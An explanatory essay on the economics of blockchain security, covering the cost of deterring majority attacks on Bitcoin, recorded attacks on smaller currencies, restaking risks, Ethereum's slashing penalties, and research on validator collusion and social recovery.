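The five per cent must be paid for every block, and Bitcoin adds a block every ten minutes. Deterring a theft of $1 billion therefore costs $50 million per block, $7.2 billion per day and about $2.6 trillion per year. With 2,000 payments in a block, the cost would be $25,000 per payment, however small the payment. Deterring a theft of $40 billion would cost $105 trillion a year, which was the output of the world economy in 2023.

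The same calculation can start from miners' pay and give the largest theft it deters. In the years before 2024, Bitcoin's miners received about $250,000 per block, which by this reckoning deters thefts of up to $5 million. Bitcoin's total value has exceeded $1 trillion, yet nobody has carried out a majority attack on it, so something these three equations leave out must be deterring attackers.

Recipients can reduce the cost by waiting longer before they treat a payment as final:

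| Time the attacker spends paying and waiting | Cost per block, as a share of the possible gain | Yearly cost of deterring a $1 billion theft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 8.55% | $4.5 trillion |
| 2 hours | 5.00% | $2.6 trillion |
| 6 hours | 1.99% | $1.0 trillion |
| 1 day | 0.57% | $301 billion |
| 1 week | 0.09% | $48 billion |

A bank settling a large debt could wait a week, but a shop could not.

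Nobody knows how much an attacker could steal, so *G* is the least certain number, and $1 billion is only an illustration. In an earlier economic model, Chiu and Koeppl held the size of the theft fixed and concluded that Bitcoin becomes safer as it grows. But an attacker with a majority would target large payments, and the more of these people make with a currency, the more there is to reverse. Budish therefore tries a second approach, in which the attacker can reverse one hour's worth of ordinary payments. Security then costs 30% of the value of all payments if recipients wait an hour, and 3.3% if they wait a day, which is roughly what a card payment costs. These estimates could be too low, because an attacker would make larger payments than the average user, or too high, because honest users would take up some of the space in the blocks.

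Larger blocks would spread the expense over more payments. If Bitcoin processed 1,000 times as many payments, close to Visa's volume, the $25,000 contribution would fall to $25, as long as the extra traffic did not also give attackers more to steal. Another option is to settle small payments elsewhere and record only occasional large totals on the blockchain, with long waiting periods. Users must then depend on whoever keeps the accounts in between.

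### Attacks that pay for themselves

The attacker also earns block rewards, which the calculation so far has left out. These rewards become valid once the attacker's chain is the longest. Budish proves that an attack has no net cost if the attacker's computing power costs no more than an honest miner's, the software does not make mining harder during the attack, and the attack does not lower the currency's price. The attacker expects to find *At* blocks, spends *AtNc* and receives *AtB*. Free entry makes *Nc* equal to *B*, so the rewards cover the spending.

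These assumptions are too favourable to the attacker, but relaxing them a little does not make attacks expensive. At a reward of $250,000, 20 blocks' worth of mining costs an honest miner $5 million. If the attacker pays 10% more than that and the currency's price falls by 5%, the attacker spends $5.5 million and collects rewards worth $4.75 million. The net cost is $750,000 plus 5% of the value of the coins that the attacker took back. With an extra mining cost and a price fall of this size, the system would have to pay miners six or seven times as much as in the table to deter the same theft. Gans and Gandal (2019), in *More (or Less) Economic Limits of the Blockchain*, calculated that with bitcoin at $10,000, a six-hour attack by someone with barely more than half the computing power would be worthwhile for any gain above $45,000.

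*"Zero Cost" Majority Attacks on Permissionless Blockchains* (Gans and Halaburda, 2023) shows that the net cost of an attack can even be negative. A miner who already has 60% of the computing power normally finds 3.6 of the network's six blocks an hour. During an attack, the miner still finds 3.6 an hour, so the income in new coins stays the same. Only these blocks will now count, but users send as many payments as before. If space is short, the attacker can fill each block with the payments that offer the highest fees, including those that other miners would have taken. The attack then pays better than honest mining even if the attacker steals nothing. This assumes that users do not change the fees they offer and that the coin's price holds. The effect should grow over time, because the supply of new coins halves about every four years and fees become a larger part of the reward.

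Leshno, Pass and Shi (2024), in *On the Viability of Open-Source Financial Rails*, reach a similar conclusion with a more general argument. They define a ledger's economic security as the lowest cost at which someone could make honest users accept contradictory records. If attackers can rent computing power on the same terms as everyone else, Bitcoin's economic security is zero, no matter how high the reward is or how long the recipient waits. A higher reward does not help because honest and dishonest miners both receive it, whereas a deterrent has to leave the attacker worse off than an honest miner.

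### Why police and courts are cheaper

Budish compares Bitcoin's computing power to the guards at a bank. A bank needs only a few guards because a robber must also overcome the police who come to help them, and faces prison if caught. Bitcoin has only the guards, so it needs enough of them to defeat any gang at any moment. The whole network's computing power stands behind every payment, so a small payment gets the same protection as a large one.

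Police and courts have economies of scale, meaning that their cost per transaction falls as the number of transactions rises. One police force can protect a thousand banks as long as robbers do not attack them all at once, and a court deters people who never appear before it. If a society spends a fixed sum *F* on law enforcement and a further *v* on guarding each dollar that changes hands, then with *V* dollars of transactions, security costs

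*F*/*V* + *v*

per dollar. The first part shrinks as trade grows. For a blockchain without legal protection, the cost per dollar is *G*/*V*, which stays the same if the possible theft grows along with trade.

Budish estimates the legal side of this comparison for the United States. Police, prisons and courts cost about $300 billion a year, and the financial industry adds about $800 billion in value. If all of that went to preventing theft, it would total about $1 trillion, or 0.1% of the at least $1 quadrillion in financial transactions. The true share must be lower, since most police work has nothing to do with banks and most financial fees pay for other things.

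An average for American finance is less informative about payments between two strangers in different countries, whose courts may not help either of them. Ordinary payments are not cheap for customers either. Leshno and colleagues cite an estimate that payment companies took in $2.2 trillion worldwide in 2022, and they see free entry for miners as a protection against such companies' market power. But that revenue pays for much more than security, and it covers far more payments than Bitcoin could process. Market power may make existing payments too expensive, but the cost of mining still rises with the size of the possible theft.

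### Losing the machines as well

Nobody has attacked Bitcoin, most likely because a majority attacker would need an enormous number of machines with no other use. Since about 2013, miners have used chips that can only compute Bitcoin's hash function. Budish estimates that all of Amazon's cloud computers would supply about 0.05% of Bitcoin's computing power, so an attacker cannot rent general-purpose computers for two hours. The attacker would have to buy or take over specialised machines, and would be left with them afterwards.

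If the attack makes the mining machines worthless, the attacker loses their value as well as the running costs. Budish puts the value of all Bitcoin mining machines at about $12.5 billion, which is 2,500 times the $5 million theft that running costs alone would deter. The yearly cost of deterring a $1 billion theft falls by the same factor, from $2.6 trillion to about $1 billion.

Securing a blockchain with stake can cost even less. Ethereum finalizes a block only if validators holding two thirds of the stake sign it, so if two conflicting blocks are finalized, validators holding at least a third of the stake must have signed both. To make finalizing conflicting blocks cost an attacker $1 billion, validators need to lock up $3 billion. At an interest rate of 5%, that costs $150 million a year.

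All this depends on the attacker losing the capital. That could happen if the attack made the currency's price collapse, which would hit mining machines especially hard. If electricity accounts for 60% of the cost of mining, a permanent 20% fall in rewards halves the value of a machine, and a 40% fall makes it worthless, since the remaining rewards cover only the electricity. But a collapse would also ruin honest miners and everyone who holds the currency, and anyone who would profit from that has a motive to attack. If the threat of collapse is all that keeps a currency safe, it is a poor place to keep a country's savings.

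The law could punish the attacker instead, but Nakamoto's design was supposed to work without it. Users could also agree to change the hash function, which would stop both the attacker's and honest miners' chips from working. This remedy is hard to repeat because miners would switch to general-purpose computers, which keep their value after an attack, and security would again depend on running costs.

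The remaining option is for the protocol to confiscate the attacker's stake and nobody else's. This is the most attractive option, but Budish and colleagues have proved that it works only if the attacker is below a certain size and the network is reliable.

### Proof of stake and useful work

Without confiscation, securing a network costs as much under proof of stake as under proof of work, although it ties up money instead of using electricity. Gans and Gandal applied the three equations to a network in which each validator must lock up a certain number of coins. The validator's cost is the interest those coins could have earned, and with free entry, validators still join until their total cost equals the total reward. If the rules double the required stake, half as many validators take part, and the total cost stays the same. Gans and Gandal also found that limiting the number of participants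 saves nothing as long as the designers can set the reward freely.

In their model, an attacker pays to hold stake for a while, as a miner pays for electricity. They acknowledge that attackers with a large stake may hesitate to damage the currency, but in the model such attackers still go ahead whenever the gain exceeds the fall in their coins' value. Slashing changes this result because it takes the coins themselves.

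Other designers have tried to make the work useful, so that the same computation secures the ledger and produces something people will buy. Pass (2026), in *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work*, shows that competition among miners cancels the advantage an attacker would gain by selling the output to recover the cost of the attack. Suppose a block pays $100 and running a machine for one block costs $1. If the work is useless, 100 machines join, and controlling half of them for one block costs $50. If each machine also produces output worth 80 cents, the net cost of running one falls to 20 cents, so 500 machines join. Controlling half of them means running 250 machines at 20 cents each, which is again $50. In general, the cost is half the block reward, as in Bitcoin.

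The useful work Pass means is running machine-learning models, and he wrote the paper while consulting for Pearl Research Labs, a company in this field. His argument is sound if the attacker cannot collect the block rewards, as he assumes. If the attacker can, the net cost of an attack is zero, as it is for Bitcoin. But the argument counts only running costs. Machines that can do useful work keep much of their value if the currency collapses, so a blockchain that relies on them lacks the protection Bitcoin gets from its single-purpose chips.

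### A ledger that refuses to be rewritten

Leshno and colleagues attribute Bitcoin's safety to its users, who could notice an attack and undo it, rather than to payments to miners. Bitcoin's software cannot do this because of how it recovers from network failures. Suppose a broken cable separates the miners of North and South America for a day. Each group extends its own chain, and when the connection returns, everyone adopts the longer one. The software cannot distinguish an attacker who has been mining in secret from a group of miners returning from such a failure. People can, because they would have noticed if half the network had disappeared. They can agree to ignore the attacker's chain, in which case the attacker has spent money on mining for nothing. Ethereum's users did something similar in 2016, when they changed the ledger to return funds stolen from an investment scheme called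 The DAO.

The three researchers built this reaction into a modified version of Bitcoin's protocol that they call Stubborn Nakamoto. The protocol assumes a known limit on how long a message takes to reach everyone, say ten seconds. A computer on the network provisionally accepts a block once enough later blocks have followed it on the longest chain. It then waits for twice the limit, or 20 seconds. If it has seen no sign by then that another honest computer might have accepted a conflicting block, it makes the record permanent. Otherwise, it stops.

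Two honest computers can never make conflicting records permanent under these rules. Suppose the first provisionally accepts a block at noon. The second receives the same chain within ten seconds. If by then the second has accepted a conflicting block and is still in its 20-second wait, it detects the conflict and stops. If it has already finished waiting, it must have accepted its block at least ten seconds before noon, so the first computer received that block's chain by noon and will stop before its own wait ends.

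This guarantee holds however much computing power an attacker has and whatever miners earn. But an attacker with a majority can halt the network, so the protocol gives up liveness to preserve safety. To restart the network, users have to agree on a new starting block that includes every block that at least one honest computer had accepted without seeing a conflict. Leshno and colleagues also prove that no open protocol that always preserves safety can recover from such attacks without outside help, because a newcomer cannot distinguish the true ledger from a forgery the attacker made with a crowd of simulated participants.

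Budish asks what an anonymous network adds if people outside it have to restart it. He imagines Goldman Sachs claiming billions of dollars' worth of stolen bitcoins and having to wait for the "Bitcoin community" to decide whether to help. Leshno and colleagues partly answer this with a protocol in which users only have to settle the status of the last few blocks, and only after an attack. That leaves much less to argue about than a completed theft would. An attack that can only cause a delay is also less tempting than one that steals money. But the guarantee fails if messages take longer than the assumed limit. An attacker also need only mine a few false blocks to deceive a merchant who has lost contact with the network without realising it. And in an emergency, users still have to trust one another's honesty and good sense rather than rely on incentives.

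### Recorded majority attacks

Attackers have succeeded against several smaller currencies. Budish collected the following cases from press reports, so the amounts are rough. Bitcoin Gold and Ethereum Classic began as offshoots of Bitcoin and Ethereum.

| Currency and date | Blocks replaced | Length in time | Reported theft | Value of all coins the day before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin Gold, May 2018 | 22 | 4 hours | $18.6 million | $1.0 billion |
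| Ethereum Classic, January 2019 | 140 | 30 minutes | $1.1 million | $560 million |
| Bitcoin Gold, January 2020 | 16 | 3 hours | $72,000 | $190 million |
| Ethereum Classic, 1 August 2020 | 3,700 | 13 hours | $5.6 million | $860 million |
| Ethereum Classic, 6 August 2020 | 4,200 | 15 hours | $1.7 million | $840 million |
| Ethereum Classic, 29 August 2020 | 7,000 | 25 hours | Unknown | $760 million |

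Running costs were as weak a deterrent as the theory predicts. In May 2018 there were about 17 million Bitcoin Gold coins, so each was worth roughly $59, and a block paid its miner 12.5 of them, or about $735. Under free entry, mining a block cost about the same. Replacing 22 blocks would have cost around $16,000, less than a thousandth of what the attacker reportedly stole. The theft equaled 74% of an average day's transactions in the week before. The same calculation for Ethereum Classic on 1 August 2020 gives a cost of about $90,000 for a theft of $5.6 million. Renting so much computing power at short notice probably cost more than these estimates, but the attackers could also collect the block rewards.

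Neither currency had the protection that specialised machines give Bitcoin. Bitcoin Gold's designers had chosen a hash function that suited ordinary graphics cards, and Ethereum Classic used the same hash function as Ethereum, whose miners had far more computing power. An attacker could rent machines for a day and return them undamaged.

The attacks did not make the currencies collapse. Four days after the first Ethereum Classic attack of August 2020, the coins' total value had fallen by about 2%. Four weeks after it, following a second attack, the fall was 12%. The following spring, their value reached a record $15.6 billion. Bitcoin SV, another offshoot of Bitcoin, was worth $2.4 billion just before an attack in June 2021 and $2.7 billion before another that August. Bitcoin Gold lost four fifths of its value between its two attacks, but these were 20 months apart and most cryptocurrencies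 fell sharply in 2018. These figures are not adjusted for movements in the rest of the market, and a successful attack on Bitcoin would attract far more attention. Still, they offer little support for the idea that fear of a collapse deters attackers.

Bitcoin Gold was not attacked every week, even if $16,000 could bring in $18.6 million. One reason is that the thief needs somebody who will hand over millions of dollars' worth of other assets within a few hours. After the attacks, exchanges waited much longer before accepting deposits in these currencies, and the second theft from Bitcoin Gold was tiny. Most large exchanges also ask customers for identification, so fear of prosecution probably deterred some people. The cryptocurrency press suspected that some attackers wanted to damage the currencies as much as to steal, a motive the reported sums would not reflect.

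Leshno and colleagues contrast Ethereum, whose users had shown they would rewrite the ledger to undo a theft, with Ethereum Classic, whose users reject such intervention on principle. Only Ethereum Classic suffered majority attacks. This fits their view that the community is the real deterrent, but Ethereum also had much more computing power, so the comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

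### One deposit for several promises

A locked deposit costs its owner interest, so owners have a reason to pledge the same deposit as security for several promises, which is called restaking. EigenLayer, which opened in 2023, made restaking popular by letting Ethereum's validators pledge their stake to other services as well, such as price feeds and the "bridges" that move coins between blockchains. The validators earn a fee from each service and agree that each may confiscate the stake if they cheat.

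Suppose that three services have separate validators, with $10 million staked for each, and that corrupting a service takes a third of its stake. An attacker then risks about $3.3 million per service, and each service is safe as long as corrupting it would gain the attacker less than that. Now suppose that all the validators secure all three services with their combined $30 million. An attacker needs a third of this, or $10 million, but can use the same $10 million to corrupt all three services at once, and can lose it only once. The total gain from corrupting all three must therefore stay below $10 million. The pool provides no more protection in total, but it can protect services worth $7 million, $1 million and $1 million to an attacker, which the separate stakes could not.

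Durvasula and Roughgarden (2024), in *Robust Restaking Networks*, study the general case, where each service may rely on a different set of validators. No attack is profitable if, for every group of services and every group of validators with enough stake to corrupt all of them,

total gain from the services ≤ total stake of the validators.

The number of groups doubles with each additional validator, so checking them all soon becomes impractical. EigenLayer's designers proposed a simpler test that can be applied to one validator at a time. For each service the validator secures, the gain from corrupting the service is divided by the fraction of the service's stake that an attacker needs, then multiplied by the validator's share of that stake. If these amounts add up to no more than the validator's deposit, for every validator, then no attack is profitable, though a network that fails this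 test can still be secure.

An accident can make a secure network profitable to attack. Suppose that Ann, Bob and Carol have each staked $10 million. Ann and Bob secure a bridge, and Bob and Carol secure a price feed. Corrupting a service requires both of the people who secure it and brings in $11 million. Attacking one service would cost the attackers $20 million in stake, and attacking both would cost $30 million for a gain of $22 million, so no attack is profitable. Then a software error destroys Ann's stake. Bob now controls the bridge alone and can gain $11 million by giving up his $10 million stake. Once Bob's stake is gone, Carol controls the price feed alone and can make the same profit. An accident that destroyed $10 million can therefore lead to the loss of all $30 million in stake and the corruption of both services.

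The simpler test would have given a warning. Bob has half the stake in each of the two services, and half of $11 million for each adds up to $11 million, which is more than his deposit.

Durvasula and Roughgarden prove that a safety margin limits such cascades. Suppose that every possible attack on the original network costs at least 10% more than it would bring in. An accident then destroys an amount of stake *L*, and a series of profitable attacks destroys a further amount *M*. Since each attack was profitable, the attackers' total gain was greater than *M*. But the validators who lost *L* and those who lost *M* could together have carried out all the same attacks at the start, at a cost of *L* + *M*. The margin therefore requires *L* + *M* to be at least 1.1 times the total gain, and so greater than 1.1*M*. It follows that *M* is less than 10*L*, and the total loss is less than 11*L*.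 An accident that destroys 0.1% of the stake can never lead to the loss of more than 1.1%. With a margin *b* in place of 10%, the total loss stays below

(1 + 1/*b*)*L*.

No better general bound is possible, but this one is most useful for small accidents. Attacking both services would have cost $30 million and brought in $22 million, which gave Ann, Bob and Carol a margin of 36%. The accident destroyed a third of all the stake, however, and the formula then allows for a loss of $37.5 million, more than they had staked.

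Knowing the margin requires estimating what a thief could take from every service, including those that have grown since the validators signed up. The margin also depends on the price of the staked currency. If the thief's gains are in dollars and the stake is in ether, a 10% fall in the price of ether would use up a 10% margin on every service at once, without any software error. Buterin warned in 2023 that the builders of such services should not expect Ethereum's users to rewrite the ledger to rescue them.

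## Who carries out the penalty

On Ethereum, the validators themselves confiscate a cheating validator's stake. One of them puts the evidence into a block, the others vote for the block, and the software then reduces the offender's balance. This works well when there are few offenders. If there are enough of them to decide which blocks become final, they would have to vote for their own penalty for it to take effect.

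### Ethereum's slashing rule

A validator can lose stake for three kinds of contradiction, according to eth2book's *Slashing*. It may sign two different blocks for the same position in the chain. It may cast two different votes for the same checkpoint, a block that marks the start of an epoch and validators vote to make final. Or one of its votes may "surround" another. Each vote names an earlier checkpoint the validator regards as settled and a later one it wants to settle, so voting to go straight from checkpoint 2 to checkpoint 5 contradicts an earlier vote to go from 3 to 4.

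All three offences carry the same penalty. Under Ethereum's *Electra* specification, which took effect in May 2025, it comes in stages:

- **At once**, the offender loses 1/4,096 of its stake and joins the queue to leave.
- **About 18 days later**, it loses a further amount that depends on how much stake Ethereum has slashed in the 18 days on either side of the offence.
- **For at least 36 days**, the rest of its stake stays locked. The software treats it as absent whatever it does, so it keeps paying the usual fines for missing votes.

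If *B* is the offender's stake, *S* is all the stake slashed in the period and *T* is the total stake, the second penalty is

min(*B*, 3*BS*/*T*).

The reasoning is that a lone offender has probably made a mistake, while many at once are probably attacking. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Validators Hold Record 43.8 Million Ether as Yield Falls* (2026) gives the total stake at the end of September 2026. With that total, a validator with 32 ether would lose:

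| Stake slashed in the same period | Second penalty |
|---|---|
| This validator's only | 0.00007 ether |
| 1% of the total | 0.96 ether |
| 10% of the total | 9.6 ether |
| 20% of the total | 19.2 ether |
| A third of the total or more | 32 ether |

An operator who carelessly runs the same keys on two machines, the usual cause of slashing, loses 0.0078 ether to the first penalty and a negligible amount to the second. Figment's *Beyond the Basics* puts the fines for missed votes at about 0.05 ether, bringing the total to about 0.058 ether, or 0.18% of the stake. The operator also forgoes about 0.08 ether in rewards while the stake is locked. But if validators with a third of all stake sign conflicting blocks, they lose their entire stake under the formula, or 14.6 million ether.

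The first penalty used to be much larger. Rated's *Slashing on Ethereum* lists the old penalty as 1 ether for a 32-ether validator. The developers reduced it when they allowed a validator to hold up to 2,048 ether, because the old fraction of 1/32 would have cost such a validator 64 ether for one mistake. *Slashing penalty analysis; EIP-7251* considered formulas in which the penalty grows more slowly than the stake. The developers instead kept the penalty proportional to the stake and made the fraction tiny, so the largest validators now lose half an ether. Almost all of the deterrent therefore comes from the second penalty.

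The validator who puts the evidence into a block receives 1/4,096 of the offender's stake. The person who found the evidence gets nothing extra, because any validator proposing a block could copy the report and claim the reward. Ethereum relies on volunteers to look for contradictions, and eth2book points out that one volunteer is enough.

### The exit queue

Honest validators who want to leave join the same queue. The software lets at most 256 ether of stake leave per epoch, or 57,600 a day, and then holds that stake for about another day. When the queue is empty, a small validator can leave in little more than a day. Validators who together hold a third of the stake would need more than eight months, so the delay is longest for groups large enough to do serious damage.

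A long queue could also let most offenders largely escape the second penalty. The code schedules that penalty for 18 days before the offender's withdrawal date, which for only a few offenders is also 18 days after the offence. But the software's record of recent offences goes back only 36 days. On a literal reading of the code, if Ethereum slashed a third of all stake in one day, only the validators in roughly the first 53 days of the queue, about a fifth of the offenders, would pay the full second penalty. By the time it fell due for the others, the software would have deleted the offences from its record, and they would lose little beyond the fines for missed votes. Ethereum's users and developers would have months to notice this and intervene, but they, rather than the code, would then be carrying out the penalty.

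EconoTimes' *Ethereum Proposal Expands Validator Exits, Keeps 256 ETH Activation Cap* (2026) describes a draft change that would let more stake leave per epoch as total stake grows. That would shorten the exit queue and so reduce the gap, but it would also let attackers leave sooner.

### When a penalty can hit only the attacker

Budish and colleagues asked when any protocol at all can guarantee that a successful attack costs the attacker money. They do not count losses that also fall on honest participants, such as a collapse in the currency's price. They found that this depends on how reliable the network is and on whether honest participants are always online:

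| Message delays | Honest participants | Can the penalty hit only the attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| Short and known | May go offline | Not if the attacker has half the resources or more |
| No known limit | Always active | Not if the attacker has a third or more |
| Known limit, possibly weeks | Always active | Yes, if the attacker has less than two thirds of the stake |

For the first row, suppose that attackers hold half the stake and honest validators hold the other half. The attackers stop communicating with the honest half and build a separate ledger, behaving exactly as honest validators would if everyone else had gone offline. The honest half keeps confirming payments, as it must if the protocol is to work with only the validators who are online. Later, the attackers publish their ledger, which contradicts the honest validators' ledger.

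Each validator signed only one ledger, so nobody has signed two conflicting statements. A user who connects at this point sees two ledgers, each with half the stake behind it and each consistent with the other half having been absent. A rule that confiscates the stake behind the first ledger would also confiscate it when the people behind that ledger are honest and the attackers built the second, so no rule can punish the guilty half in both cases. This limit applies to Bitcoin and to proof-of-stake systems that follow the longest chain. An attacker with less than half the resources can seldom rewrite Bitcoin's ledger, so there is little to punish.

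If messages can be delayed without limit, attackers can sign twice and still escape the penalty. For example, honest validators in America, honest validators in Asia, and attackers who can communicate with both might each hold a third of the stake. When messages between America and Asia stop arriving, the attackers tell each honest group that they have heard nothing from the other. Each group then sees two thirds of the stake taking part and has to continue, because the silent third may have crashed. The attackers vote with both groups, and two contradictory ledgers become final.

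The signatures that prove the attack are split between America and Asia. If communication between the two can be delayed without limit, the delay can outlast any period for which the protocol locks up stake. The attackers can then withdraw their stake and sell their coins before anybody can compare the signatures. A collapse in the price would not hurt them, because they would no longer own any coins. This makes the second theorem stronger than the first, because the protocol cannot make the attack costly even if it is allowed to harm honest participants as well.

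The third theorem is a positive result, in which Budish and colleagues construct a proof-of-stake protocol with two time limits. One is the normal delay of a message, perhaps a second. The other is the time people need to communicate when the network is failing, by telephone if necessary, which could be days or weeks. The protocol normally runs at the speed of the first and recovers from an attack at the speed of the second. If stake stays locked for longer than the second limit, the evidence reaches everyone before the attackers can withdraw it.

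Two thirds is a natural limit. Suppose attackers have 60% of the stake and honest validators have 40%. As on Ethereum, two conflicting final blocks prove that validators with at least a third of the stake signed both. Once the protocol excludes them, the attackers have at most 27% left against the honest 40%, and the honest validators can agree on how to continue. If the attackers start with two thirds, they may have as much left as the honest validators. They can also finalise blocks without any honest votes. Budish and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Tas and colleagues which implies that no protocol can do better if it must also keep working whenever the attacker has less than a third.

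These theorems justify two features of Ethereum that can look like needless burdens on honest validators. Long withdrawal delays give evidence time to arrive, and fines for absence push validators to meet the condition of always being active. But Ethereum has no automatic procedure for the slow recovery, so if two conflicting blocks became final, its users would have to choose between them.

### Finding accomplices without risk

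The usual argument for slashing is that it makes it risky for a validator to seek the accomplices it needs to reverse a payment. Without penalties, the validator could sign two conflicting blocks, see who joined in, and lose nothing if nobody did. With slashing, the two signatures are evidence against the validator, so it has to risk the penalty before it knows whether anyone will help.

Chung and Liu-Zhang (2026), in *Too Late to Slash*, object that validators can find out whether enough others would join an attack before signing anything that could get them slashed. Willing validators publicly declare that they would take part. A declaration is not a vote for a conflicting block, so the slashing rule does not apply to it. If the validators who have declared by a deadline hold too little stake, everyone goes on validating honestly. If they hold enough, they finalise two conflicting blocks,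 keep the evidence out of all later blocks, and withdraw their stake. In ordinary lending, a bank can seize the collateral itself. Here, the penalty is a transaction that takes effect only when it appears in a final block, and the validators who would be penalised decide which blocks become final.

Suppose 100 validators have each deposited 32 ether, an attack needs 67 of them, and success would bring each participant 0.01 ether. If only 50 are willing, the attempt ends at the deadline and they neither gain nor lose anything. If 70 are willing, each gains 0.01 ether and keeps all 32. Changing the size of the deposit would not change either result. In the inequality *pD* ≥ *G*, the probability *p* of a penalty falls to zero once the group is large enough, so no deposit *D* can satisfy it, however small the gain *G*.

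Chung and Liu-Zhang prove that it is a Nash equilibrium for every rational validator to follow this plan. The equilibrium is "ex post", meaning that none of them would regret following the plan after learning which of the others were honest and which were rational, so they don't have to estimate in advance how many will join. If enough rational validators follow the plan, each strictly prefers taking part to staying honest.

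Universal honesty is also an equilibrium, because one small validator gains nothing by declaring itself willing if everyone else stays honest. But in the model the declaration also costs the validator nothing, even though slashing was supposed to make this first step expensive.

Designers could pay members of the group to report one another, or punish members for making the declarations. Chung and Liu-Zhang describe how the group could counter both measures. To discourage informing, members can post deposits that they all lose if the blockchain slashes any of them. Informing is then unprofitable if each deposit is at least as large as everything its owner could earn by it. To avoid punishment for the declarations, members can make them anonymously. A rule that never convicts an honest validator could not then convict the members, because someone else might have made the declarations.

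The result applies only if the group can finalise any two conflicting blocks and also exclude any transaction it chooses, which takes more power than creating a contradiction alone. On a chain where a block needs two thirds of the votes, it would take about two thirds of the stake, which is also the limit of Budish and colleagues' positive theorem. The two papers' results are therefore consistent. Below that size, the penalty can work, and a declaration by too small a group has no effect.

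The model also leaves out any fall in the price of the staked currency, and the claim that any gain is enough depends on this omission. If the attack lowered the price by 1%, a validator with 32 ether would lose the equivalent of 0.32 ether, or 32 times the gain in the example. The validators would also have to hold their coins for almost 17 months, because two thirds of Ethereum's stake, or 29.2 million ether, would take that long to exit at the current rate. The group could not shorten the exit queue by voting, because other users' software would reject blocks that broke the exit rules. It would have to suppress the evidence for all that time, while everyone else could see it doing so. Chung and Liu-Zhang describe their construction as idealised and say that slashing may still be useful against carelessness.

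### Paying members to betray the group

A month later, Naderi and Gramoli reached a much more hopeful conclusion about STAKE, the protocol that pays members of an attacking group to betray it. They assume that fewer than a third of participants are Byzantine, more than a third are honest, and the rest are rational. Out of 100 participants, for example, 33 might be Byzantine, 33 rational and 34 honest. If the rational participants joined the Byzantine ones, together they would have 66 votes and could create contradictory ledgers during a network failure.

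STAKE adds a stage between the vote on a block and the final decision, in which members of an attacking group can inform on the others. A rational member can pretend to go along with the attack while collecting the others' conflicting signatures. Everyone then submits an encrypted message and reveals its contents only after the messages have spread, so an attacker cannot tell that anyone has informed until it is too late to pose as an informer. Honest participants divide the attackers' deposits equally among the informers, who also get their own deposits back but have to sit out a number of rounds.

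Let *s* be each participant's stake, ℓ the money it could try to spend twice, *f* the number of Byzantine attackers and *k* the number of rational participants. If all the rational ones betray, each earns *fs*/*k*. To create two ledgers, the attackers must cut the network in two places. If each cut succeeds with probability *p*, a rational participant who stays loyal can expect to gain *p*²ℓ and loses the stake *s*. Ignoring the small chance of three or more ledgers, betrayal pays better when *fs*/*k* > *p*²ℓ − *s*, or

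*s*/ℓ > *p*²*k*/(*f* + *k*).

A stake of $5 is enough for every $1,000 a participant can spend, assuming equal numbers of Byzantine and rational attackers and a 10% chance for each cut. If the Byzantine attackers give their profits to the rational ones, the required stake doubles to $10.

These figures depend heavily on *p*, which Naderi and Gramoli assume rather than measure. If the attackers could cut the network at will, the $5 would become $500. The formula also holds only if a loyal member always loses the stake. That happens only if enough others betray, since an alarm from too few may not reach all the honest participants in time. In the example with 100 participants, 17 of the 33 rational ones must betray. Someone who expects everybody else to stay loyal has less reason to betray than the formula implies, so loyalty could be an equilibrium too.

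The two papers differ mainly because of how many participants are honest. Chung and Liu-Zhang allow any mixture, and their attack goes ahead when enough validators are rational. Naderi and Gramoli guarantee that more than a third are honest, so the rest can never reach the two thirds needed to control a chain like Ethereum. In STAKE, honest participants also deduct an attacker's stake themselves as soon as they receive valid proof, whereas in Chung and Liu-Zhang's model they have to wait for a finalized block that contains the penalty.

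STAKE makes two further assumptions. The first is that the amount at stake stays constant, so nobody can withdraw before the evidence arrives, as the attackers do to escape in Budish and colleagues' second theorem. The second is that members of the group do not post deposits to bind one another. Such a deposit might cancel the reward here too, because a betrayer has to include its own name in the proof. STAKE also requires knowing how much money each participant has outside its stake, and an anonymous participant could hide coins in another account. Naderi and Gramoli say this requirement suits regulated blockchains that check who their validators are, such as Redbelly, with which Gramoli is affiliated.

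A reward for betrayal can replace some of the honest participants but not all of them, because someone outside the group still has to receive the proof and act on it.

### Leaving the decision to users

If the validators will not carry out the penalty, the users can do it through social recovery. They install software that goes back to the last undisputed block, deletes the offenders' stake and continues from there. The offenders can keep producing blocks on the old version, but their coins are worth little if nobody else uses it. Chung and Liu-Zhang therefore limit their result to automatic slashing, and say that outside authority may be the only effective remedy after such an attack.

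Users can tell from conflicting signatures whom to punish. If a majority only censors transactions, there may be no such proof, and users would have to judge from circumstantial evidence who was responsible.

Buterin (2015), in *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff*, had already noticed that punishing double-signing requires an extra rule. Users' computers must reject any version of the ledger that leaves out the evidence for too long. A computer that has stayed online can apply this rule because it recorded when the evidence appeared. One that connects a month later finds a version with the evidence and a version without it. It cannot determine whether validators suppressed the evidence or somebody published it only yesterday, so it has to ask another source.

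Buterin calls a mechanism objective if a computer can follow it securely using only the rules and the published data, and subjective if it also needs outside information, such as news or reputation. An oracle that only counts votes is objective, so it cannot distinguish an honest majority from a corrupt one. If 80% of the voters answer "B", the published data are the same whether 20% of the voters took bribes or 80% did, but people who can look up the answer can tell which happened.

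He proposed letting voters decide as usual but allowing anyone to challenge the result with a large bet. A challenge splits the mechanism into one version for each answer, as in Augur, and users choose which to keep. Say a voter normally earns $10 for agreeing with the majority, and the bet is $500. If users keep the truthful version, a voter who challenges a false majority gains $550, and one who challenges a true majority loses $600. A voter can therefore profit by challenging a lying majority, which makes telling the truth the only equilibrium.

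This adds something a larger deposit cannot, because the attackers do not control the people who make the final decision. But the calculation assumes that those people choose correctly. Buterin concedes that his scheme is "really just a clever formalism for a reputation system". He also wanted to keep such decisions rare, since users cannot investigate every dispute, and some users are machines that cannot investigate at all. A machine could follow whichever version's currency has the higher price, on the theory that informed people will pay more for the honest one. An attacker could fool the machine for as long as they could outbid everyone else.

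Proof of stake needs a little of this outside information even when nobody is attacking. Validators who have withdrawn their stake still have their old keys and can use them to sign a different history, starting from a time when they did have stake. There is then nothing left to confiscate. Users who were online at the time will ignore the forgery, but a newcomer sees two histories with valid signatures. The solution, which Buterin calls weak subjectivity, requires newcomers, and anyone who has been away for longer than the stake lockup period, to get a recent block's hash from a source they trust. In Bitcoin, a newcomer can compare how much computation went into each chain without asking anybody.

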